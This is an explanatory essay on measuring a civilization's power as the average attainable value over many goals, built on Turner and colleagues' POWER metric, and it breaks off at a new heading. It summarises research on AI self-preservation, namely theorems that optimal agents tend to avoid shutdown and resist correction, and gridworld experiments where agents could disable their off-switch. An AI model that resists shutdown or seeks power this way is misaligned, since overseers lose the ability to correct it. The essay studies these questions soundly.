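# Measuring a civilization's power by how well it could achieve many different goals

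## Power as the average of what can be attained

In the theory of artificial agents, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. One way to measure it is to calculate how well an agent could achieve each of many goals and then take the average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined this average precisely for a single decision-maker in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The same average for a whole civilization would measure how much it can do.

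An index that averages over many goals bears on whether we can measure how much a civilization is able to do without first deciding what it should do. Using energy use or economic output as the measure makes that decision by picking one thing to count. An average spreads the choice over many goals, but someone still has to decide which goals to include and how to weight them.

### An island with three states

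The formal setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of artificial intelligence where programs learn from rewards. The example of a small invented island illustrates all of its few parts.

The island is always in one of three *states*: forest, pasture or bare rock. Each year the islanders take an *action*. They can leave a forest standing, or clear it and have pasture the next year. They can graze pasture lightly and keep it, or overgraze it and have bare rock the next year. Cleared forest does not grow back. Nothing grows on the rock, so rock is a *permanent outcome*, a state the island can enter but never leave. A *policy* is a plan for what to do in every state, for example "clear the forest, then graze lightly".

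A *goal*, or reward function in the technical literature, is a rule that gives every state a number for how good it is by that goal. Someone who wants wool might give forest 0.4, pasture 0.9 and rock 0.1. Someone who wants many kinds of birds might give forest 0.8, pasture 0.3 and rock, where seabirds nest, 0.5. Each year, the islanders collect the score of the state they are in. Later scores count for less, because a score t years ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a *discount rate* between 0 and 1, and islanders with γ near 1 are far-sighted.

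Let γ be 0.9. Islanders who keep the forest forever collect 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + … = 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 under the wool goal. If they clear it at once and then graze lightly, they collect 0.4 this year and the equivalent of 8.1 from all the later years of pasture, for a total of 8.5, which is the most any policy can achieve. Turner and colleagues call this best total the optimal value of the state and write it V*(s). When the agent is a person, Turner calls it *attainable utility*, meaning the value that an agent can expect for a given goal if it pursues that goal as well as it can.

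### From one goal to many

Alexander Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional account of power, one of many in philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take it from a book by Faridun Sattarov on power and technology. Money is power in this sense because it helps with so many goals. A person in restraints has little power because restraints interfere with nearly all goals. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner also cites as linguistic evidence that French uses one word, *pouvoir*, for both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to".

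If V*(s) measures how well an agent in state s can achieve one goal, then the average of V*(s) over many goals measures how well it can achieve a range of them. The weights in that average are the *goal distribution*. The figures below are for the island, with equal weight on wool and birds and γ at 0.9.

| State | V*, wool | V*, birds | Average V* | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.25 | 0.85 |
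| Pasture | 9.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 0.70 |
| Rock | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

Turner and colleagues find two faults in the plain average. An agent gets credit for the state it is already in, over which it has no control. By the wool goal pasture has a V* of 9 and forest only 8.5, though islanders in either state can have pasture from next year on, and the extra half point is a bonus for where the island happens to stand. The totals also grow without limit as γ approaches 1. On the rock the wool total is 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.9, 10 when it is 0.99 and 100 when it is 0.999, while the islanders can do exactly nothing in all three cases. The corrected definition is

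POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the score of the present state and E is the average over the goal distribution. The capitals set the quantity apart from the everyday word.

Subtracting R(s) leaves only the scores from the next step onward. Their weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales them to sum to 1. With γ at 0.9, next year counts for 10 percent, the year after for 9 percent, and the one after that for 8.1 percent. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future scores under the best policy for each goal, averaged again over the goals, and it stays within the range of the scores however far-sighted the agent is. On the island, forest and pasture now tie at 0.9 under the wool goal. Forest still leads overall because under the bird goal it is worth 0.8, while pasture is worth at most 0.5, which the islanders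 could reach only by ruining the pasture for the seabirds' sake.

Forest has more POWER than pasture because the trees do not grow back. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where all scores lie between b and c. For scores between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.9, the limit is 0.1, which is less than the 0.15 difference between forest and pasture. The limit approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so a far-sighted civilization gains or loses very little POWER through changes that it can quickly undo.

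### How the score grows with the options

Two goals are few to average over. Turner and colleagues use infinitely many in their worked example. Each goal gives every state an independent random score, with all scores between 0 and 1 equally likely.

An agent in a terminal state can't leave, so for any goal it receives that state's score forever. If each state's score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there will choose whichever state scores higher. Its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

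In the intermediate case, the agent can visit a neighbouring state but must return on the next step. If the neighbour scores higher, the best policy is to go back and forth. Under the best policy, the agent receives the larger of the two scores on every odd step and its home state's score on every even step, which gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters and POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, POWER falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58. At every γ in between, the state ranks above the dead end and below the state with two lasting options, as intuition suggests.

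The dead end scores 1/2 rather than 0 because an agent with no choices still receives the value of its only future, and any given future is worth 1/2 on average under these goals. The part of the scale that reflects control therefore runs from 1/2 to 1.

The pattern generalizes. Suppose that an agent can move in one step to any of k permanent outcomes. For each goal it picks the one with the highest score, M, and remains there, so its POWER is the average of M. All k draws fall below a number x with probability x^k, and M therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − x^k. The average of M is the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or

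POWER = k/(k + 1).

As before, one attainable outcome gives a POWER of 1/2 and two give 2/3. Nine give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. A POWER of 0.9 means that, for a goal drawn at random, the best outcome within reach scores 0.9 on average, not that the agent can fulfil nine goals in ten. Returns diminish steeply. A civilization that goes from one possible future to two gains 1/6, while one that goes from 99 to 100 gains about 0.0001. Near the top of the scale, large differences in what two civilizations can do would show up only in the third or fourth decimal place.

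POWER also has a ceiling, E[max R(s)], which is the highest score any state has under each goal, averaged over goals (Turner and colleagues, Proposition 5.4). POWER can't exceed this ceiling because it is a weighted average of future scores, and no average can exceed its largest entry. An agent reaches the ceiling if it can get to every state in one step with certainty and can stay in any state. With N states and independent uniform scores, the ceiling is N/(N + 1).

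An agent's POWER is lower when a goal takes time to reach, as well as when the goal is impossible. On the island, a third goal, quarrying, would give rock 1 and the other states 0. Islanders who start from forest need two years to lay the rock bare, and the year of pasture on the way lowers their score from the maximum of 1 to 0.9.

An older approach counts the options directly. Christoph Salge and colleagues define *empowerment* as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose n, and that in some worlds empowerment keeps alternating between even and odd n. They also describe two states with equal empowerment at every n, where one lets the agent secure an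 early prize and a late prize independently and the other forces a trade-off between them. POWER differs between the two states because some goals include both prizes.

### From an artificial agent to people

V* and POWER both assume that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, which overstates people's power. For example, there is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but as Turner and colleagues remark, it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

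The repaired definition replaces the best policy with the best one that the agent knows about. Consider a world with five terminal states. An agent that learns by trial soon finds its way to three of them, but reaching either of the other two requires a single action out of 10^(10^10), which no agent would find by chance in any reasonable time. With uniform scores and a fully far-sighted agent, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and has a power of 1/2. One that has learned the way to the three accessible states has a power of 3/4, and one that understands the whole world has a power of 5/6. The world is the same in all three cases, and only the agent's knowledge differs. On this definition, a discovery therefore raises a civilization's power even before anyone acts on it.

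Turner applies the idea to people with the *attainable utility landscape*. This can be pictured as a graph with goals along the bottom and, above each goal, how well a person could achieve it given what they know how to do. Settlers surveying a valley estimate parts of this graph when they ask about drinking water, soil and trade goods. Ore doesn't raise the graph until their tools can reach it. If they farm the soil and pollute the river, one part of the graph rises and another falls. An event can also affect the landscapes of different creatures in opposite ways. When the sea covers a forest, the prospects of survival fall for the deer and rise for the fish.

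Turner describes power as the human's average ability to achieve goals from some distribution, which is the average height of the graph weighted by that distribution. He was interested in how the graph changes when people switch on an AI system. A machine that turns everything into paperclips would leave a tall spike above the goal "paperclips" and next to nothing anywhere else, and the average would collapse. If a system lowers the graph nowhere over some set of goals, the average over that set cannot fall, whatever the weights. But for any particular set of weights, the average can hold steady or rise even if the graph falls in places, because a large gain on some goals can offset a total loss on another. In one of Turner's sketches, for example, an AI helps people with most projects, is especially good at painting things blue, and blocks every attempt at torture.

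POWER began as a property of an AI agent's position in its world, and the landscape applies it to a person's position in a world that may contain AI. It is easy to describe humanity as having more or less power too, as Turner does on AXRP when he says that advanced AI could leave humanity with less "collective say over how the future ends up". The index takes the phrase literally and treats a whole civilization as the agent, as though its members could follow a single plan.

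### Measuring and predicting

Turner and colleagues devised POWER to predict behaviour, and most criticism of their work concerns the predictions. Some of their theorems are only about the measure. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, up to a relabelling of states, then the state with more options has at least as much POWER under at least half of the ways to reassign the scores. In their theorems about behaviour, which require further conditions, optimal policies tend to lead to states with more options, and so to avoid shutdown, which in these models is usually a single state with a single future. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concluded that an intelligent agent would "very probably resist correction", since most goals it might have conflict with human ones.

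The move that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals, even in the original paper. Turner and colleagues construct a world in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of the goals. On AXRP, Turner gives the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. They could spend a moment on an upgrade that adds the missing place, but for most destinations it is better to go immediately.

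The philosopher David Thorstad turns this gap into a general objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates two claims conflated in a well-known thesis of Nick Bostrom's. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad objects to "premise shifting", arguing that the theorems are about keeping options and avoiding shutdown and do not support this stronger claim.

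A measure needs only Goal Realization, because it makes sense to say that one civilization could do more than another even if it never used the extra ability. Thorstad also observes that an agent can seek POWER in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. That POWER can serve such different purposes is a serious gap for someone who wants to predict a disaster, but it is the right property for measuring ability without first choosing a purpose.

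Thorstad's complaint about "motivational inertness" is similar. We learn little about how an agent will act on its actual scores from the fact that most reassignments of those scores favour staying switched on. Thorstad imagines an agent that gives shutdown a score of 3 and every other state 2 or less. It will shut down, whatever agents with reassigned scores would do. Shutdown is the best state for this agent's actual goals, even though its average over random goals is lowest there. The example doesn't refute the measure, but it does mean that a high index would not show that a civilization is well placed to get what it actually wants.

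*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and that they leave out moral understanding and moral motivation. In its example, someone who meets an old lady can help, insult, mug or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a mugging. Both objections concern which goals agents will have, so they don't apply to a measure of ability. The example does show that an average over all goals includes harmful ones, so a civilization's capacity for mugging counts towards its index. Thorstad's "wise fool" problem is more relevant to the measure. He objects that the models make agents clever enough to overpower humanity but describe their minds in the crude terms of simple reinforcement learning. A table of states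 with a score for each is a crude picture of an AI system, and an even cruder picture of a civilization.

Turner has since warned against treating the training reward as the goal of the resulting system. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards a system for optimizing from whatever functions the system learns to optimize internally. This distinction weakens any inference from "most reward functions make this behaviour optimal" to "most trained systems will behave this way". It does not affect the index, which involves no training. In the index, a reward function is only a rule that an analyst uses to score the futures a civilization could bring about, and nobody supposes that the civilization has adopted it.

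Another of Turner's cautions partly applies to civilizations. He says on AXRP that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, because it deals with optimal policies and with agents that observe the whole state of the world. No civilization plans optimally or observes everything. The repaired definition accounts for imperfect planning by using the best policy the agent knows about, but the 2019 theory has no equally simple repair for ignorance of the present state.

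One of Thorstad's arguments against the predictions also applies directly to the measure. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network in which every state leads to every other in one step and each consists of a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Agents that enter can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, entering is optimal for most goals. A defender can accept this, but then Dreamland offers an easy way to remove the danger. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard the sheep-counting states as nearly equivalent, but then the number of states no longer supports the conclusion about shutdown either.

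The same arithmetic applies to a civilization. Suppose Dreamland has 99 states and its inhabitants can stay in whichever they like. If goals score each state independently and uniformly at random, a civilization confined there forever has a POWER of 0.99, while one that can still choose between two meaningfully different lasting futures has 2/3. If every goal must instead give all the sheep-counting states the same score, Dreamland's POWER drops to 1/2, the value of a dead end. The inhabitants can do the same things in both calculations. The result changes because of a judgement about which differences between states a goal may take into account, which the formula does not supply.

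## Averaging over random goals

Dreamland's score depends on which differences between states matter. An analyst might hope to avoid making that judgement by using a goal distribution that favours no outcome over any other. Nobody could then object that civilizations score higher for resembling the analyst's own. The analyst also wouldn't need to survey what people want, and the average would include goals that nobody has thought of yet.

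The usual way to generate a random goal is to give each state of the world a score, drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Statisticians call such scores *independent and identically distributed*. No state is more likely than another to score well, and knowing one state's score for a goal doesn't help predict the others. The random scores between 0 and 1 in the earlier calculations were drawn this way. Turner and colleagues note that the distribution used there is the maximum-entropy distribution, which means that it assumes as little as possible about the scores beyond their range.

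### Counting outcomes

Whatever the lottery, the POWER of a civilization that can choose among k permanent outcomes is still the average of the highest of k draws, regardless of which outcomes they are. A civilization that can choose among a hundred permanent constitutions has the same POWER as one that can choose only among a hundred permanent colours for its flag.

The lottery does affect how much each extra outcome is worth. If F(x) is the probability that a draw is no higher than x, one more outcome raises the average maximum by

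∫ F(x)^k · (1 − F(x)) dx.

This integral is positive for every lottery with more than one possible result, and it shrinks as k grows. Each additional outcome therefore increases POWER, but by less than the one before. Lotteries differ only in how fast these gains shrink.

Economists had already reached the same ranking by asking how to compare sets of options by the freedom they give the person choosing. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three axioms. The first is that any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose. The second is that two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts all three axioms must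 rank sets by counting their options, a principle they call naive.

The standard objection uses a travel example. By the first axiom, someone who can only take the train is exactly as free as someone who can only drive a blue car. If each of them also gets a red car, they are still equally free by the third axiom, so a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a train and a red car. Few people would agree, because a second car in another colour adds almost nothing. Some later economists have measured how diverse the options are, and others have counted only the options that somebody might have reason to choose.

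For permanent outcomes, POWER with independent, identically distributed scores satisfies all three axioms, so the objection applies to it too. With uniform scores, both travellers have a POWER of 2/3. Suppose that nine goals in ten give the two cars the same score, and the tenth scores them independently. The pair of cars then gives a POWER of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, barely more than the 0.5 for a single car. But an analyst can make this correction only after deciding that colour matters less than the means of transport, and drawing goals at random was supposed to avoid such decisions.

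Pattanaik and Xu's axioms give only a ranking. They place a hundred options above ninety-nine but don't determine how far above. POWER also measures the gap, which matters once a civilization has to take risks to gain options.

### What holds for most relabellings

The permutation result of Turner and colleagues appears to remove the need for a lottery, because it holds for any goal distribution, however lopsided. Suppose there are three permanent outcomes, A, B and C. One civilization is stuck in A, and another can either stay in B or move permanently to C. A single goal with the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 can have those scores assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The civilization with a choice receives the higher of the scores for B and C, so it does worse than the first in the two assignments where A scores 0.9 and better in the other four.

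The proof pairs assignments instead of listing them all. An assignment favours the civilization in A if A scores higher than both B and C. Swapping the scores of A and B then gives an assignment that favours the civilization with a choice, because that civilization can choose B and get the highest score. Different assignments give different results when swapped, so the assignments that favour the civilization in A cannot outnumber those that favour the one with a choice.

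The argument also applies to a distribution of goals. A *relabelling* swaps the scores of states in the same way for every goal in the distribution. All the distributions that relabelling can produce from a given one make up its *orbit*. If one state's options contain a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second under "most" distributions in the orbit. In the theorem, "most" means only that at least as many distributions give the first state more POWER as give the second more.

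If the scores are independent and identically distributed, exchanging them changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member and the state with more options has at least as much POWER under that distribution. For other distributions, "most" means most relabellings, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to arise in practice. They also observe that a distribution concentrated on a dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER. Someone who has settled on one distribution, such as the goals of people now alive, can't tell from the theorem whether it belongs to the majority.

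The count also compares only two states at a time. Suppose one civilization ranks above a second for 60 percent of an orbit's members, and the second ranks above a third for 60 percent. Both rankings may hold together for as little as 20 percent of the members, so the order of all three need not hold for most of them. An index that places many civilizations on one scale needs a particular distribution.

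### The shape of the lottery

The permutation result does not apply when neither civilization's options contain a copy of the other's, which is typical when one of them takes a risk. Suppose a cautious civilization can bring about any of 100 permanent outcomes with certainty. A bold one can aim for any of a billion permanent outcomes, but whichever it chooses, it goes extinct on the way with probability p. Extinction counts as one more outcome, and the lottery gives it its own score. How large can p be before the bold civilization has less POWER than the cautious one?

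The POWER of the bold civilization is (1 − p) times the average best score among a billion outcomes, plus p times the average score of extinction. With uniform scores, the best of a billion outcomes averages almost exactly 1 and extinction averages 0.5, so this POWER is about 1 − p/2. The best of 100 outcomes averages 100/101, or about 0.990, which equals 1 − p/2 when p = 2/101, or about 0.02.

The break-even risk is very different if scores are drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Most outcomes then score low and a few score far higher, with fewer than one in a hundred above 5. The best of k outcomes has an average score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is 5.19 for 100 outcomes and 21.30 for a billion. The break-even risk is therefore (21.30 − 5.19)/(21.30 − 1), or 0.79.

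In an even more extreme distribution, each goal gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to all the others, and each of the world's N outcomes is equally likely to be the one that scores 1. POWER is then the share of all outcomes that a civilization can reach. The scores of different outcomes are no longer independent, but relabelling the outcomes still leaves the distribution unchanged, so it favors none of them. The bold civilization has more POWER even if its chance of survival is only one in ten million.

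| Scores | Best of 100 | Best of a billion | Extinction | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Exponential with average 1 | 5.19 | 21.30 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the rest | 100/N | 1,000,000,000/N | 1/N | 0.9999999 |

These are toy calculations, but the disagreement between them is not a quirk of the numbers. Uniform scores have a ceiling, and a civilization with 100 outcomes is already within 1 percent of it, so the other outcomes are worth almost nothing. Exponential scores have no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in the number of outcomes adds another 2.3. A civilization that accepts an even chance of extinction to reach the billion outcomes falls from 0.99 to 0.75 on the uniform scale. On the exponential scale it rises from 5.2 to 11.2. (Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded scores, but cutting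 off the exponential lottery at some very high score would change these figures very little.)

The principle of assuming as little as possible leads to different distributions of scores depending on what is held fixed. The uniform distribution has maximum entropy if the range is fixed, while the exponential does if scores are positive and their average is fixed. An analyst must therefore first decide whether goals have a best possible score or only a typical one, which depends on what goals are like.

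All these calculations give extinction an average score because they treat every outcome alike. If extinction scored 0 instead, the break-even risk would fall to 0.01 for uniform scores and 0.76 for exponential ones. That change would require a judgment about the value of one outcome, though hardly a controversial one.

### Desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow works out what an agent with random desires would do. Like Thorstad, Gallow targets Bostrom's thesis about what intelligent agents would pursue. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random number to each way the world might turn out, representing how well that outcome would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers all have the same expected value, are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and are independent of one another.

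The symmetry condition excludes exponential scores, but the disagreement about risk remains. Uniform scores and normally distributed (bell-curve) scores both satisfy Gallow's conditions, and Gallow uses normal scores for some of the results. With normal scores, the best of 100 outcomes is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion is about 6.09 above it. The break-even risk is then 1 − 2.51/6.09, or about 0.59, compared with 0.02 for uniform scores.

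Gallow proves that for any two acts in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The same holds for any two complete plans for a series of decisions, if Sia picks a plan at the start and keeps to it. This fits the formula for POWER exactly, since every plan has the same expected score. Some positions still carry more power than others, because a civilization gains POWER only from being able to pick a different plan for each goal.

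Chance reduces this gain. Suppose that one act leads to one world for certain, and another leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. For Sia's random desires, the expected satisfaction from the gamble varies less than that from the sure act, because a high number for one of the gamble's worlds often comes with a lower number for the other. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the value of an act has a standard deviation of σ times the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is σ for the sure act and 0.71σ for the gamble. Gallow concludes that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A civilization therefore scores higher on the index if it controls exactly what its actions bring about. Ten sure options have a POWER of 1.54σ above the mean, compared with 1.09σ for ten such gambles, each between its own two worlds.

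Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia can take the prize on offer each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Sia takes the first prize only if it beats all the others, which happens one time in ten with ten identically distributed prizes. But keeping options open can mean risking death. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Survivors face the same choice again. If all else is equal, a Sia that commits to a plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because so many plans begin with a round of roulette. Similarly, the bold civilization outscores the cautious one because death is just one of a very large number of outcomes.

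The formula omits some drawbacks of having more options. Gallow points out that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that having them may provoke resentment and competition from people with fewer. POWER never falls when a civilization gains an option, because the formula assumes that choosing has no drawbacks. An analyst can include these drawbacks only by describing them as part of the world, for instance with states in which a civilization's neighbours have become hostile.

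### Similar outcomes and simple goals

Gallow's independence condition has drawn the same objection as the counting of cars. One reader of a draft Gallow posted wrote that if worlds share features, their scores shouldn't be independent. Two futures that differ only in the position of one grain of sand would satisfy almost any real desire equally well. But if scores are independent, these two futures are as likely as any other pair to score at opposite ends of the scale.

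As a remedy, another commenter on the draft suggested describing the state of the world by a thousand numbers and drawing goals from a *Gaussian process*, a way of generating random functions that can give similar inputs similar values. Agents in this world can gain technology and resources that increase their control over those numbers, and the commenter expected nearly all of them to do so early on. In reply, Gallow declined to predict the result. More plans begin by acquiring power, which makes an agent more likely to choose one of them, but these plans also leave more to chance, which makes an agent less likely to choose them.

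The effect of similarity on the index is easier to calculate. Suppose that scores are normal with standard deviation σ and that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ. On average, the best of k outcomes then exceeds the mean by √(1 − ρ) times as much as it would if the scores were independent. For 100 outcomes with a correlation of 0.99, the excess is 0.25σ, a tenth of its value for independent scores. For two outcomes with independent scores, it is 0.56σ, so a civilization with two such outcomes has more POWER than one with a hundred near-copies. The second civilization would need tens of millions of near-copies to match the first.

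These figures match intuition much better than a plain count does, but they require some basis for choosing the correlations. Calling two futures similar means claiming that they should have similar value under most goals, and people can disagree about that. A biologist might consider two lifeless planets almost identical, while a geologist might not.

Weighting goals by simplicity would favor goals that give similar outcomes similar scores, without anyone having to list which outcomes are similar. Each goal could be written as a computer program that calculates its scores, and a goal whose shortest program is L bits long could get a weight proportional to 2^(−L). A goal whose program is ten bits longer would get about a thousandth of the weight. Almost every goal whose scores are drawn by lottery would have negligible weight, because no program for it is much shorter than the full table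 of its scores. For a billion outcomes and scores to two decimal places, that table takes up nearly a gigabyte. A rule such as "the more trees, the better" fits in a few lines and gives similar forests similar scores.

Simplicity depends on the programming language, though. A goal that takes a single word to express in one language may take many lines in another. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using an interpreter, which is a program of fixed length, so the lengths of a goal's shortest programs in the two languages differ by a limited number of bits. But a difference of only 20 bits changes the goal's weight by a factor of about a million.

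Weighting goals by simplicity can also reverse the ranking that holds under most relabellings. In the example with three outcomes, let A be an empty planet, which is easy to describe, and let B and C be two elaborate societies. Suppose "only A counts" takes 2 bits to describe, while "only B counts" and "only C counts" take 5 bits each, so the weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/32. The civilization confined to the empty planet then has four times the POWER of the one that can choose between two societies. A simplicity weighting is therefore no more neutral than the lottery. One alternative is to give up neutrality and average over goals that people might hold.

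### Random goals in experiments

Random goals had a practical use in AI research before Turner and colleagues defined POWER. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses AI systems whose designers specify the wrong goal. A factory robot rewarded only for assembling widgets may break expensive equipment along the way, and correcting its goal afterwards won't repair the damage. The designers don't know which mistakes they will make, but broken equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one they should have specified. The paper's method, *attainable utility preservation*, therefore penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

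Let Q_i(s, a) be the value that the agent can attain for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward for an action becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R(s, a) is the reward that the designers specified and both sums run over the auxiliary goals. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the scores, provided that they are all positive.

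Turner and colleagues tested the method in five *gridworlds*, tiny board-like environments where an agent moves from square to square. In one, the agent could reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could recover it. In others, it could bump into a walking person or disable its own off-switch. An agent gained 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the damage, but it couldn't observe the deduction. By default it had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a random score between 0 and 1.

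The experiments needed only five random goals. If the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, an experimenter would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "avoid side effects". Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values are correlated across goals, so that an action which ruins one goal tends to ruin others. This suggests that an average over random goals can reflect a real loss of ability even though the goals are arbitrary. However, the worlds had only dozens of states, and each contained a single, deliberately placed side effect.

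The version of the agent that learned without a model of its world failed in the environment with the off-switch. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. The penalty compares an action with doing nothing for only one step, and an agent that did nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 for every step spent switched on, the change was 1. It would have been 250, at the discount rate used, if the penalty had compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down. Turner and colleagues suggested comparing the consequences several steps ahead.

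Larger worlds were a harder test for attainable utility preservation. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours and small disturbances can spread chaotically. The paper described the method as needing further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied it to SafeLife. The agents had to build or remove patterns of cells, and received no reward for leaving the green cells alone. The experimenters measured side effects by how far the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed naturally.

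SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could never get enough experience to learn how well it could achieve a goal that gives each state an independent random score. The experimenters instead used a single auxiliary goal. An agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each of the agent's observations into one number, which became the score. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve that goal before it began to train on its task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

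| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

All these results come from the environments the agents trained in. A simpler penalty for any difference from the initial state prevented more side effects in two of the three static tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

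Turner and colleagues again suggest that attainable values are strongly correlated across goals, since one arbitrary goal was enough. But that goal was far from a set of independent random scores, because it came from a network that had learned the regularities of the world. When they used a random projection of the agent's observations instead, side effects fell by 48 percent in the task where new cells appeared, but only slightly in the others. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also didn't improve results the way extra goals had in the gridworlds. SafeLife is thus better evidence for using goals that reflect the structure of the world than for using goals with independent scores.

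In his dissertation, Turner recast the problem as a game in which a human tells the AI its objective only after a delay. Until then, the AI does best by maximizing its expected performance over the objectives the human might reveal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted the penalty's strength during operation, with statistical guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

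Unlike POWER, the penalty adds up absolute changes, so a gain counts against an action as much as a loss. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that evades shutdown gains ability for almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would leave it free to do so. POWER is an average, so gains offset losses. On the island with three states, clearing the forest rather than leaving it for another year raises the attainable value for wool from 8.05 to 8.50 and lowers it for birds from 8.00 to 5.12. The absolute changes add up to 3.33, while the net change is a loss of 2.43. If the gain for wool had also been 2.88, the average would have stayed the same, even though the islanders had lost more than a third of what they could achieve for birds.

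## Averaging over goals that people might hold

When every state gets an independent random score, the resulting goal can depend on the position of a single grain of sand, and it's hard to see how anybody could hold such a goal. The argument for leaving these goals out has two premises. The first is that they make up almost all of the average, because goals with any pattern that a person could recognise are a vanishing share of the total. The second is that the ability to achieve them is worthless. A civilization that learns to arrange a billion grains of sand in any order has gained nothing by it if nobody could ever care about the order. It follows that only the goals people do, might or reasonably could hold should carry weight.

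The first premise is hard to dispute. One could object to the second that control over sand may indicate control over things people care about, much as random goals stood in for the designers' real goals in the gridworlds. But that is only a reason to use random goals as a proxy, which an analyst who is willing to say which goals matter no longer needs.

The conclusion has three versions, depending on which goals count. If only the goals that people now hold count, and every islander wants wool, then forest and pasture tie at 0.9 and the islanders lose nothing by clearing the last trees, even if their grandchildren will want birds. Counting goals that people might come to hold gives the forest some credit, but the analyst then has to judge how likely each goal is. The economists Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, proposed the third standard, which counts the preferences a reasonable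 person could have, whether or not anyone has them. The analyst then has to judge which preferences are reasonable, but doesn't have to forecast which ones people will have.

### Cruel, induced and future goals

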